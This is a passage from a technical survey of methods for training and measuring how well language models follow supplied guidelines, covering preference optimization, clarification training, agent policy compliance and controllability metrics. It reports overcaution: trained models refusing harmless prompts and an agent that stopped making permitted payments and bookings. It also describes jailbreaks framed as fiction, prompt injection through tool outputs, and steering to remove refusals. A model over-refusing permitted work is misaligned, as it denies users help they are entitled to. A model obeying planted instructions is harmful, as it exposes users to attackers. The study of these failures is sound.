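Instructions with many constraints create another problem for preference pairs. Suppose an instruction has six constraints, A to F. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and another satisfies D, E and F. Preferring the first because it satisfies more constraints also teaches the model to ignore E and F. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) solves this by changing the instruction to suit the response. The method replaces E and F with their opposites, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The first response now satisfies all six constraints and the second only D. The method then swaps the roles by reversing A, B and C instead, so that the second response satisfies all six.

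On SysBench, which tests whether models follow a system prompt over five turns of conversation, this method raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B to 67.1, compared with 62.5 for DPO. The 70B model scored 77.8 with this method and 70.6 with DPO. These results are useful for supplied guidelines because SysBench puts the constraints in the system prompt. But reversal assumes that following a constraint and following its opposite are equally good lessons. Reversing "never recommend a medicine" would train a model to recommend medicines on request, which helps it switch between guidelines but could weaken a built-in safety rule. Reversal is also harder for a guideline like "be friendly", which has no equally clear opposite for a judge to check.

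Reversal and IOPO both aim for instructions that no single response can satisfy together. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, point out that real instructions are often related in other ways. "Under 100 words" and "under 200 words" have nested sets of valid answers, while the sets for "50 to 150 words" and "100 to 200 words" partly overlap. A model trained only on incompatible instructions could learn that every change to the instruction requires a new answer, even though an 80-word answer is still valid when the limit rises from 100 to 200 words.

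Li and colleagues' CRPL generates changed instructions of all three kinds. In some of its pairs, the chosen response satisfies both the original and the changed instruction, while the rejected response satisfies only the one that isn't the prompt. A separate program checks each constraint. Training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on 12,000 pairs built from IFEval instructions raised its score on held-out IFEval instructions from 71.2% to 90.7%. AutoIF, an earlier method that also checks responses with code, reached 74.1%. Part of this gap probably comes from training on IFEval's own kinds of constraint, since CRPL scored 82.2% with pairs built from a different benchmark. On FollowBench, which includes constraints that code can't check, the two versions of CRPL reached 55.4% and 57.5%, compared with 50.9% before training and 52.5% for AutoIF. These comparisons don't separate the effect of overlapping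 instructions from that of stricter checking.

### Writing a guideline from contrasting queries

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the queries and has the model write the guideline, whereas the methods so far start with an instruction or a set of preferences. The method, SGASA, is meant for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as fiction or teaching material. It begins with a small, balanced set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

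The model writes a guideline that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones by intent, target and how usable the answer would be. It then generates more prompts of both kinds and keeps those whose label it confirms in a majority of repeated checks. It applies the guideline to 200 of them and rewrites it using up to eight harmful prompts it failed to refuse and up to eight harmless ones it refused. After four revisions, the model keeps the version that scores best on another 200 prompts.

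The model needs to see both kinds of error when it revises a rule. The first draft of the tutor's rule might be "refuse any question about taking something for an illness". The question about ancient Egypt would be among the over-refusals, and the revision could limit the rule to advice for someone who is ill now. If the model saw only the medicines it had wrongly recommended, every revision would probably make the rule broader.

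SGASA then has the model answer prompts with the guideline in context and trains it by imitation to give the same answers without the guideline. Next, it applies DPO to pairs of right and wrong responses that the newly trained model gives to the same prompt. The contrast between queries therefore shapes the guideline and the choice of training prompts, but the DPO loss is standard.

The table shows results for two Qwen3 models on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts that got a safe response, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse.

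| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6 / 96.7 | 52.4 / 96.2 |
| OpenAI's usage policies in the prompt | 83.6 / 95.7 | 90.0 / 95.7 |
| SGASA's guideline in the prompt | 95.7 / 96.2 | 92.4 / 96.2 |
| After imitation training, no guideline | 90.0 / 83.3 | 94.3 / 80.9 |
| After DPO as well, no guideline | 87.6 / 84.3 | 94.3 / 81.9 |

Putting the guideline in the prompt made both models much safer with almost no increase in over-refusal. Training the guideline into the models preserved most of the safety but made them worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the 8B model went from refusing about 3% of harmless prompts to about 16%. DPO barely changed this. Its effects are also smaller than the average gap of about seven points between the automatic scores and human evaluation of the imitation-trained models.

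The over-refusal appeared mainly near the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts look less like jailbreaks, the 8B model answered 97% before the two training stages and 95% after them. Safety kept rising as Wang and colleagues added imitation-training examples of both kinds, but beyond 150 to 200 of each, the models refused many more harmless prompts.

The quality of the written guideline also mattered. Qwen3-4B's own guideline called for responding as usual to clearly fictional prompts, so a harmful request set in a screenplay could get through. The 8B model's guideline required refusing certain requests "even in a fictional context". Giving the 4B model this guideline raised its average of the two WildJailbreak scores from 77.6 to 92.8.

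Even with a well-drawn boundary, the trained model remained vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. Two automated attacks searched for prompts likely to break each model. After both training stages, one attack's success rate against the 8B model had fallen from 76% to 46%, and the other's from 84% to 65%.

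## What do contrasts between actions in a conversation teach?

The clinic's guideline "check for other medicines before you recommend one" governs what the assistant does at a given turn and leaves the wording open. Other guidelines of this kind specify when a model should answer, refuse, or hand the user over to a person. If the assistant hasn't yet asked about other medicines, a pair of two painkiller recommendations doesn't teach the clinic's guideline, because both responses violate it.

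*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), which trains a model on pairs that contrast two actions. It deals with ambiguous questions, which models often answer by guessing what the user meant. The experiments don't use a written guideline, but in effect they teach the model to ask a clarifying question if the user's question is ambiguous and to answer it otherwise.

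### Building the first pairs

ACT treats "Which year?" and "Could you tell me which year you mean?" as the same action. Its experiments use only two actions, clarifying and answering, though the method allows more.

Training starts from conversations in which each assistant turn has a correct response and a label for the action it takes. The correct response is used as the chosen one. Gemini Ultra 1.0, a large Google model, writes the rejected response when instructed to continue the same conversation with the wrong action. This resembles RLCD's prompting for opposite behaviour, except that the chosen response comes from the dataset.

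ACT also needs an action classifier, which labels each response with its action, and a user simulator, which answers the model's questions as the user would. Chen and colleagues prompted Gemini to serve as both. Each task also has a scoring rule that compares the model's final answer with the correct one.

### One question through the training loop

Training on the first pairs alone would be ordinary DPO. But the smaller model may already be very unlikely to write Gemini's wrong response, so making that response even less likely would change little. ACT therefore samples a response from the model being trained (an "on-policy" response) and uses it to update the pair before each training step.

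In one of the paper's examples, a financial table lists a company's total liabilities as $1,305 for 2018 and $909 for 2019. The user asks, "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" Suppose this question came up in training, and the correct action was to ask a clarifying question.

If the model answers "$909", the classifier labels the response as an answer. This is the wrong action, so the response replaces Gemini's as the rejected one, while the dataset's clarifying question remains the chosen one. The same would happen if the model guessed "$1,305" and the user did mean 2018, because ACT checks the action before the content.

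If the model instead asks "Which year are you asking about?", it has taken the right action, so ACT simulates the rest of the conversation. The simulated user replies "2018", and the model answers "$1,305". The classifier labels this as an answer, which ends the conversation, and the scoring rule compares it with the correct figure. They match, so the whole exchange becomes the chosen item, and Gemini's premature answer remains the rejected one.

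The model could also ask the right question and then answer "$909" anyway. ACT would reject this exchange, although the dataset's chosen response is also a clarifying question. The pair would no longer contrast two actions, and training on it would make the model's good question less probable along with the bad answer.

### Choosing the action and getting the answer right

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B with instruction and preference training, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations from each of three tasks. PACIFIC has questions about financial tables and text, and Abg-CoQA has questions about a passage. In AmbigSQL, which the researchers created, the model turns requests into database queries. They had Gemini make half of the requests ambiguous by removing details.

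They compared ACT with imitation of the correct responses and with DPO. In each DPO pair, Gemini Ultra wrote the chosen response and the weaker Gemini Pro wrote the rejected one, regardless of which actions the responses took. In the table, "action" is accuracy for AmbigSQL and macro F1 for the other two tasks. Macro F1 averages the scores for clarifying and answering, so a model can't do well by always taking the more common action. "Outcome" is the score for the final answer after any clarification. It measures word and number overlap for PACIFIC, similarity in meaning for Abg-CoQA, and the percentage of queries that return the right result for AmbigSQL.

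| Conversations | Training | PACIFIC, action | PACIFIC, outcome | Abg-CoQA, action | Abg-CoQA, outcome | AmbigSQL, action | AmbigSQL, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Imitation | 69.0 | 61.3 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 77.4 | 21.9 |
| 50 | DPO | 59.4 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 35.9 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 80.8 | 43.6 |
| 100 | Imitation | 82.3 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 69.4 | 97.2 | 43.3 |
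| 100 | DPO | 61.3 | 31.5 | 49.9 | 64.5 | 97.0 | 45.3 |
| 100 | ACT | 86.0 | 62.0 | 51.1 | 71.4 | 99.2 | 48.0 |
| 250 | Imitation | 86.9 | 63.3 | 45.1 | 59.8 | 99.8 | 51.0 |
| 250 | DPO | 87.7 | 62.5 | 46.8 | 70.9 | 99.9 | 47.0 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 52.3 |

ACT had the best outcome score in all nine comparisons, but better outcomes didn't always come from better choices of action. With 50 PACIFIC conversations, it beat imitation by 13 points on action but by only 0.6 on outcome. On Abg-CoQA, none of the methods learned much about when to ask. DPO with 250 conversations chose the right action 88% of the time, but its macro F1 was 46.8, exactly what a model with that accuracy would score by taking the same action every time. ACT's 53.3 is only a little higher, so its better outcomes on this task probably came mostly from better answers.

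The advantage is also specific to small datasets. With 250 AmbigSQL conversations, a model trained by imitation already chose the right action almost every time. Imitation on all 14,000 conversations gave an outcome score of 63.1, well above ACT's best. Gemini Pro 1.5, given ten example conversations and told to reason first, reached 70.3 without further training.

### What each part of ACT contributes

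Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using 50 PACIFIC conversations. The last column covers only the conversations in which the model asked a question.

| Training | Action | Outcome | Outcome after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| Action pairs without on-policy sampling | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
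| Action pairs and sampling, without simulation | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The contrast between actions is essential, since choosing the actions at random produced a worse model than imitation did. On-policy sampling added 6.6 points to the action score. Simulation added less than a point to that score, but it added 7.1 points to the outcome after asking. So a trainer could probably skip the simulation if the clinic's assistant only needs to ask about other medicines. Simulation matters more if the assistant also has to use the reply well.

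However, the evaluation used the same kind of classifier and simulated user as ACT's training. Only the full method included training with that simulated user, so some of the last gain may come from the model adapting to how it replies.

### Applying ACT to a written guideline

ACT works only if the classifier can recognise the action, and real responses often combine several actions. The clinic's assistant might write, "Do you take any other medicines? If not, try ibuprofen." This response both asks a question and makes a recommendation, but a classifier with two labels can assign only one. The guideline's author would need to decide whether such a response complies, then define the labels accordingly.

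The classifier must also read the earlier turns, because a recommendation is fine if the user has already answered the question. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes this argument about company policies, which often require an agent to look something up or get explicit confirmation before it acts. Its checker reads the whole dialogue, and it caught more violations and blocked fewer actions than checkers that look only at the details of the action.

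A written guideline also has to specify the correct action at each turn. In ACT, the dataset's labels do this, and Chen and colleagues concede that whether a question needs clarifying is sometimes a matter of opinion. Because the labels are fixed, ACT as they tested it also teaches the model a built-in rule. To teach the model to switch actions when the guideline changes, a trainer could put the guideline in the prompt and swap the preferred and rejected responses when it requires the other action.

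Another problem is that simulated users can be more cooperative than real people. The simulated user in the IMFT example supplied exactly the missing fact, but a real patient might reply "just my usual ones" or ignore the question. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with real people on 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent and scoring, and found that the two groups behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in evaluations. In ACT, simulated users also affect training, so a model could learn to ask questions that only a very cooperative user would answer properly.

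### More actions and longer tasks

Later work applies similar contrasts to agents, which are models that call tools such as a booking system. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing details and declining. They started with requests that a tool could handle immediately, then either removed details so that the model should ask for them, or removed the tool from the model's list so that it should decline. A conversation that was right for one version of a request could then serve as the rejected example for another.

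Training Llama 3 8B to imitate only the good conversations raised its score for asking for details from 0.64 to 0.81, but lowered its score for correct tool calls from 0.84 to 0.46. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many examples of asking but hadn't learned when to call a tool instead. With contrastive training, it scored 0.92 for asking and 0.86 for tool calls. These results come from a single run, mainly in Korean.

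In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) train a model without a simulated user. At each step of an expert's conversation, the model proposes four actions, and the most probable one that differs from the expert's becomes the rejected action. They tested this on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with written policies and a simulated customer. Qwen3.5-9B trained this way completed 41.4% of tasks, compared with 21.7% after imitation and 20.9% after DPO on complete records of successful and failed attempts. Online reinforcement learning reached 40.0%, but each training step took about eight times as long. One weakness is that the method treats any action that differs from the expert's as wrong, even if it would have worked just as well.

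Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trains an agent on contrasts between its own successes and failures, taking each pair from the point where two attempts at the same task diverge. Training on 161 pairs raised the average reward only from 0.338 to 0.355, on the same benchmark tasks that supplied the pairs. An earlier version made the agent worse, apparently because its training prompts lacked the planning instructions the agent received in use.

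### Learning from violations of a written policy

Most of these studies measure only whether an agent completes its task, not whether it complies with a policy. The best-designed test of compliance so far is in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), a single-author preprint. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the text that the tools return. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each setting and used a program compiled from it to check every tool call. For example, the banking program forbids payments to any recipient not named by the user or in the account history.

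Qwen3-8B attempted the training tasks several times. The chosen trajectories completed the task without a violation. The rejected ones broke the policy on the same task, and Yu cut them off after the first turn with a forbidden call. Every contrastive version in the table started from a model that had imitated compliant successes, used the same chosen trajectories, and differed only in the rejected ones. The results are percentages on held-out tasks, averaged over three training runs for every trained model except the one that used successful attacks.

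| Rejected trajectories | Share of these that violate the policy | Violations after training | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| None (imitation only) | – | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Failures without a violation | 0 | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| Successful attacks | 54 | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| Any failures | 55 | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
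| Policy violations | 100 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |

The trained agent broke the policy less often when the rejected trajectories broke it more often. Contrastive training on failures unrelated to the policy didn't reduce violations compared with imitation. This is good evidence that the model learned from the violations themselves, not just from more training. Cutting the trajectory at the forbidden call may also help. The violation rate was 9.2% with this cut and 16.9% with a random cut, but the comparison used one run and the difference could be due to chance.

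Some of this learning carried over to new situations. When Yu left the office tasks and their policy out of training, violations on those tasks still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Most of the improvement was on tools that the office and travel settings share, such as email. Violations for deleting files, which only the office setting allows, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

The figures are somewhat less convincing because the same program selected the training data and counted the violations, and because Yu wrote the policies with the benchmark's attacks in mind. The program also makes mistakes. Of 71 successful training attempts that it marked as violations, 26 had only done what the user asked. The study measures compliance with the policy, but doesn't test whether the agent's behaviour changes when someone edits it.

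### Avoiding an action altogether

An agent can also comply by never using a tool that the policy restricts. After training, Yu's agent made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 trajectories, down from 24.4. It stopped creating calendar events on travel tasks, and its success on travel tasks that require such changes fell from 64.3% to zero. The safe trajectories in the banking data included no legitimate payments, so "never pay" fitted the pairs as well as "never pay a stranger". Queries on both sides of a guideline's boundary are meant to solve this same problem. But the data did include 25 legitimate calendar events, so some examples of both kinds aren't always enough.

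The agent learned part of the distinction. In 41 matched situations where one version of a call was permitted and the other forbidden, its rate of forbidden calls fell from 56.1% to zero, while its rate of permitted calls rose from 19.5% to 24.4%. All the permitted calls were payments or emails.

After contrastive training, Yu's agent made no booking changes in 60 simulated conversations on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, yet it passed 31.7% of them. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the right response to some tasks in this benchmark is to refuse, which probably accounts for the passes.

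Pairs that penalise excessive caution may reduce it. For *ToolRLA* (2026), compliance officers labelled 2,038 pairs of responses to sensitive financial queries, and training on them produced an agent that wrongly refused 8% of requests. Adding about 300 pairs with a helpful response chosen over an overcautious one, and doubling DPO's $\beta$ to 0.2, cut this to 1.5%. *ToolRLA* made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much the new pairs contributed. For the clinic, such a pair could begin after the patient has listed every medicine they take, with a suitable recommendation as the chosen action and asking about medicines again as the rejected one.

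## How is controllability measured?

Counting violations isn't enough to measure controllability, because an agent can avoid breaking a rule about payments by making almost no payments, as Yu's agent did. Each measure in use covers only part of controllability.

### Behaviour with and without the guideline

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of responses that follow the guideline:

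$$\text{compliance}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(c, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if a judge decides that response $y_i$ follows guideline $c$, and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) uses a similar measure for personas. A model writes statements in the voice of a persona with a given stance. GPT-4 is given each statement with that stance and its opposite, and chooses which stance the statement is more likely to support. Because the judge must choose one, a vague statement that supports neither can still count as a success.

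A compliance rate includes whatever the model would have done anyway. Sensitivity corrects for this by subtracting the model's score without the guideline:

$$\Delta(c) = S(\pi, c) - S(\pi, \varnothing)$$

$S$ can be any score, such as the compliance rate, and $\varnothing$ means that the prompt contains no guideline. Before training, for example, Castricato and colleagues' 7B model avoided the forbidden subject 64% of the time when told to and 67% of the time without being told, so its sensitivity was −3 points. After training, its sensitivity was +17 points.

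Sensitivity can also be zero either because the model ignored the guideline or because its behavior already matched it.

Subtracting the score without a guideline from the score with one isolates the guideline's effect only if both scores come from the same model. *A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA* (Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction sensitivity" for a comparison between two versions of each model, one trained with guidelines in its prompts and one trained without them. In testing, the first version receives the guideline and the query, while the second receives only the query. The difference between their scores therefore combines the effect of the guideline with the effect of different training.

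Another problem is that, when a test compares two guidelines, subtracting the second version's baseline score removes very little beyond what any model would score by ignoring the guidelines. The second version never sees either guideline, so it receives the same prompt twice and its two sets of answers should be about the same. For example, its "detailed" answers were between 0.98 and 1.01 times as long as its "concise" ones, whichever training method the researchers used. Measuring what the training added would also require giving the guidelines to the model as it was before training.

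### The gap between a strict and a permissive guideline

Instead of removing the guideline, a researcher can replace it with an opposing one. Wanaskar and colleagues do this for refusals, using the guidelines "Refuse any potentially harmful request" and "Only refuse clearly dangerous requests". The refusal gap for a query is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \big|\Pr(\text{refuse} \mid x, c_{\text{strict}}) - \Pr(\text{refuse} \mid x, c_{\text{permissive}})\big|$$

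They apply it to 1,000 prompts of varying harmfulness, and detect refusals by searching the responses for 25 typical phrases.

Wanaskar and colleagues set a target of 1, which isn't right for every query. A model should refuse a clearly dangerous request under both guidelines and answer a harmless one under both, so the correct gap for either is 0. A model would have to make mistakes to average 1 on prompts that include such requests.

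The gap also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging over queries. The paper defines the gap for each query in one place and as the difference between two overall refusal rates in another. If a model ignores the guideline and refuses at random half the time, its overall refusal rates are about equal, so the second definition gives a gap close to 0. But if the researcher samples one response per guideline for each query, the model will refuse under exactly one guideline for about half the queries. The average per-query gap is then about 0.5, although the model has no controllability.

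The gap also doesn't show whether the answers under the permissive guideline are safe. Wanaskar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a harder version:

$$\text{gap}^{*}(x) = \text{gap}(x) \times \big(1 - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, c_{\text{permissive}})\big)$$

This lowers the score of a model that gives harmful answers under the permissive guideline. But because it keeps the absolute value and refusals are harmless, a model that always answers under the strict guideline and always refuses under the permissive one gets a perfect score. Subtracting the permissive refusal rate from the strict one without taking the absolute value would give this model a score of −1.

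The same paper measures control over length by comparing answers under "At least 200 words with examples" and "At most 50 words". The score is the average length under the first guideline divided by the average length under the second, and the target is above 4. A model that writes 300 words under the first and 60 under the second scores 5. This meets the target, even though the short answers break the word limit and would count as failures in a plain compliance rate.

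### Helpfulness and compliance together

Zhang and colleagues combine usefulness and compliance in the CoSA-Score, named after their framework, Controllable Safety Alignment. A judge gives each response a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. A second judgment, $f$, is +1 if the response is safe under the supplied guideline and −1 if it isn't. With $N$ guidelines and $M$ queries for each, the score is

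$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{ij}\, f_{ij}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by $N$ but not by $M$, so it sums the scores for all the queries under a guideline and could reach 40 with 40 queries per guideline. The published scores range from −0.12 to 0.60, so they must be averages over queries as well. The formula above therefore also divides by $M$.

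A helpful answer raises the score if it complies with the guideline and lowers the score if it violates it. A refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so it scores 0 even when the guideline called for one.

### Four models on the same ten queries

Suppose ten users ask what to take for a minor illness. The strict guideline tells the model to decline these questions, and the permissive one tells it to answer by naming a suitable medicine. Each of four models responds to all ten queries under both guidelines, giving 20 responses per model. Assume every answer is fully helpful ($h = 1$) and every refusal has $h = 0$. A refusal under the permissive guideline counts as a failure in the compliance rate.

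| Model | Under the strict guideline | Under the permissive guideline | Compliance rate | Refusal gap | CoSA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | declines all 10 | declines all 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers | answers all 10 | answers all 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Switches correctly | declines all 10 | answers all 10 | 100% | 1 | +0.5 |
| Switches the wrong way | answers all 10 | declines all 10 | 0% | 1 | −0.5 |

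The model that always answers earns ten points under the permissive guideline and loses ten under the strict one. The model that switches correctly earns ten points and loses none, so its average over 20 responses is 0.5. The model that switches the wrong way loses ten points under the strict guideline and earns none under the permissive one. Both switching models have the same refusal gap, although one does the opposite of what its guidelines require.

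None of the three measures distinguishes a model that always refuses from one that always answers, though a school would surely prefer the first. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of responses that are helpful but unsafe, which is 0% for the first model and 50% for the second. This share also helps distinguish models with the same nonzero CoSA-Score. For example, a model scores 0.5 if it gives fully helpful, compliant answers to half its queries and declines the rest, or if it gives such answers to three quarters of its queries and violates the guideline in the remaining quarter.

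In this example, perfect behaviour scores only 0.5, because the strict guideline leaves the model nothing helpful to say. The best possible score depends on how many queries have an answer that is both helpful and compliant, so CoSA-Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

The result also depends on how the judge scores polite refusals. If the judge gives "tell a parent or teacher" a helpfulness of 0.5 instead of 0, the model that switches correctly scores 0.75 instead of 0.5. The model that always refuses rises from 0 to 0.5, which is what the model that switches correctly scored under the stricter judge.

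A response that violates a guideline is not penalized if it is also completely unhelpful. For example, if a user asks the game studio's model for a battle scene and it describes a severed limb instead, the response gets $h = 0$ and therefore a score of 0.

### CoSApien: detailed guidelines with their own queries

All of these measures depend on the quality of the queries and guidelines they use. Zhang and colleagues built a small test, CoSApien, around guidelines that a real deployer might write. Two specialists in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) drafted ten scenarios. The researchers cut these to five, including the game studio, the public prosecutor and the book publisher for Arab and Islamic regions. Each scenario has a detailed guideline and 40 queries, for a total of 200 queries. Two other specialists reviewed the scenarios and queries. People judge the responses.

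The queries are of three kinds. For a game studio that permits violence, Zhang and colleagues give these examples:

- Allowed: how to beat the villain in the last mission.
- Disallowed: a storyline in which a character makes hateful remarks about another's religion.
- Partly allowed: a scene of two friends duelling with wooden swords, alongside a sexual scene between them.

If every query were either fully allowed or fully disallowed, a model could do well just by deciding whether to answer or refuse each one. A partly allowed query requires the model to provide the allowed content and leave out the rest. Only 21 of the 200 queries are partly allowed, about four per guideline, so a single response changes the success rate on them by nearly five percentage points.

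The test also uses different queries for each guideline, so it doesn't show how a model's answer to the same query changes from one guideline to another. Many models would decline to write the hateful storyline even without a guideline, and on that query they would look as controllable as a model given the studio's rules.

Zhang and colleagues also generated a larger set of 3,200 queries with eight guidelines, which makes results less dependent on a few queries. The guidelines come from templates that list which broad categories of risk are allowed, such as violence or privacy violations. But a template that allows "violence" can't test whether the model follows an exception for severed limbs.

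### ECLIPTICA: the same queries under ten guidelines

ECLIPTICA, a test designed by Wanaskar and colleagues, combines each of 300 fixed queries with ten guidelines, which gives 3,000 cases. The queries average fewer than seven words, and 25 come from each of 12 subjects. One query is "How should we handle corporate tax avoidance?"

The ten guidelines call for answers that are neutral, conservative, liberal, aware of regulation, empathetic, safety-first, educational, concise, professional or creative. Each guideline has three expected characteristics. For example, a concise answer should be brief and direct, with minimal elaboration.

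The researchers derived the guidelines from 10,000 preference pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data. For each pair, they asked five language models to write a guideline under which the chosen response would be right and the rejected one wrong. They kept a pair only if at least three of the five models produced guidelines with similar meanings. After grouping the results into ten types, they had two people rate each guideline for clarity, safety and how easy it was to act on, and kept those that both rated at least 4 out of 5.

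This process favours guidelines that are easy to interpret. A deployer's guidelines may be harder to interpret, and ECLIPTICA doesn't test how a model handles ambiguous ones. Its guidelines mostly concern style and point of view, and none is a prohibition as specific as "never recommend a medicine".

Holding the query fixed makes it much easier to attribute a change in the answer to the guideline. But the evaluation samples responses with some randomness, so two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance.

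### Fidelity times shift

ECLIPTICA's score is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{score} = \text{fidelity} \times \text{shift}$$

Fidelity measures how well a response matches its guideline's expected characteristics. Shift measures how much responses to the same query differ between guidelines. Both use embeddings, so a program can calculate them without a model or a person judging each response. The target is 1.

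The paper defines fidelity in two ways. One is the similarity between the response and the expected characteristics. The other is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct guideline after comparing the response with a typical embedding for each guideline. These can give different results. For example, a moderately cautious answer may closely match the characteristics expected under the safety-first guideline, but the classifier may split its probability between that guideline and the conservative one, which also calls for caution.

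Multiplying fidelity by shift prevents a model from scoring well by giving the same answer every time, but it also rewards larger changes than the guidelines require. For example, a model with a fidelity of 0.9 and a shift of 0.3 scores 0.27, while a less faithful model with a fidelity of 0.6 and a shift of 0.5 scores 0.30.

A shift near 1 would often be a bad sign. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to physically intimidate a neighbour. The model answers under all ten guidelines are refusals that suggest mostly the same lawful steps, such as keeping a record of incidents and using a mediator, in different tones. This is good behaviour, but the answers share most of their meaning, so their shift should be fairly small.

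The lower end of the scale is also hard to interpret. Model versions that received no guideline scored between 0.20 and 0.24, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean a model has achieved a fifth of the possible control. Wanaskar and colleagues acknowledge that large changes in style can produce a high score, and use other tests alongside this one.

### Success only if the answer is coherent

A strong attempt to control a model can make its text worse. This is a particular concern in activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it is writing instead of giving it a written guideline. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, therefore count a response as a success only if it is also coherent. When the aim is to produce a behaviour, the score is

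$$\text{steerability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(y_i)\,Q(y_i)$$

$B$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is 1 if the response is coherent and 0 otherwise. When the aim is to suppress the behaviour, $1 - B$ replaces $B$.

The researchers apply this to refusals, using a language model to make both judgments. Without $Q$, a model that produced gibberish in reply to a harmful request would count as having successfully stopped refusing. In their experiments, strong attempts to remove refusal from Qwen2.5-3B made its text less coherent, and the model's score fell.

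Each response's behaviour and coherence scores have to be multiplied before averaging. If 60% of responses show the behaviour and 60% are coherent, the final score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how many responses do both. Multiplying the two averages would always give 0.36.

Coherence is a much weaker requirement than helpfulness. If the tutor responded to the headache query with a well-written paragraph on the causes of headaches, the answer would count as a success because it is coherent and recommends no medicine, but the child would still not know what to do.

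### Steering as movement

Most of these measures score only a few aspects of a response, so they can miss unrequested changes in others. If the instruction "use simpler words" also makes the tutor's answers half as long, a judge that scores only vocabulary won't detect the change in length.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure such changes by treating a text as a point in space. Each dimension is an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. Their experiments use reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all of which a program can calculate by fixed rules. Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^*$ the position the user asked for and $\hat z$ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

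$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

The next step splits this error into two parts. The part along the direction of the request is *miscalibration*, which means moving too far or not far enough. The part at right angles to it is a *side effect*, a change that the user didn't ask for:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat z)_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat z)_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

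Miscalibration is relative to the movement requested, while orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is relative to the movement that actually occurred.

For example, suppose a text starts with a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, and the model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The result is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.3 too formal, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.316$. The requested movement was 0.4, so the miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The actual movement was $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.424$, so the orthogonality is $0.3/0.424 = 0.71$. An ordinary judge would see that the text had become harder to read, as requested, and might well call it a success.

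### How large the side effects are

Chang and colleagues tested models on 64 texts with 32 requests each. They sampled evenly across the possible requests, so unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" were as common as "more formal and longer". Each request changed three of the four attributes, with words like "slightly" or "much" to indicate how far. The scoring used the same broad steps as these words, so it was no more precise than the requests.

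The model with the smallest side effects, Llama 3.3 70B, still had a median orthogonality of 0.718, about the same as in the worked example. It typically moved a text about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random positions. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly decreased.

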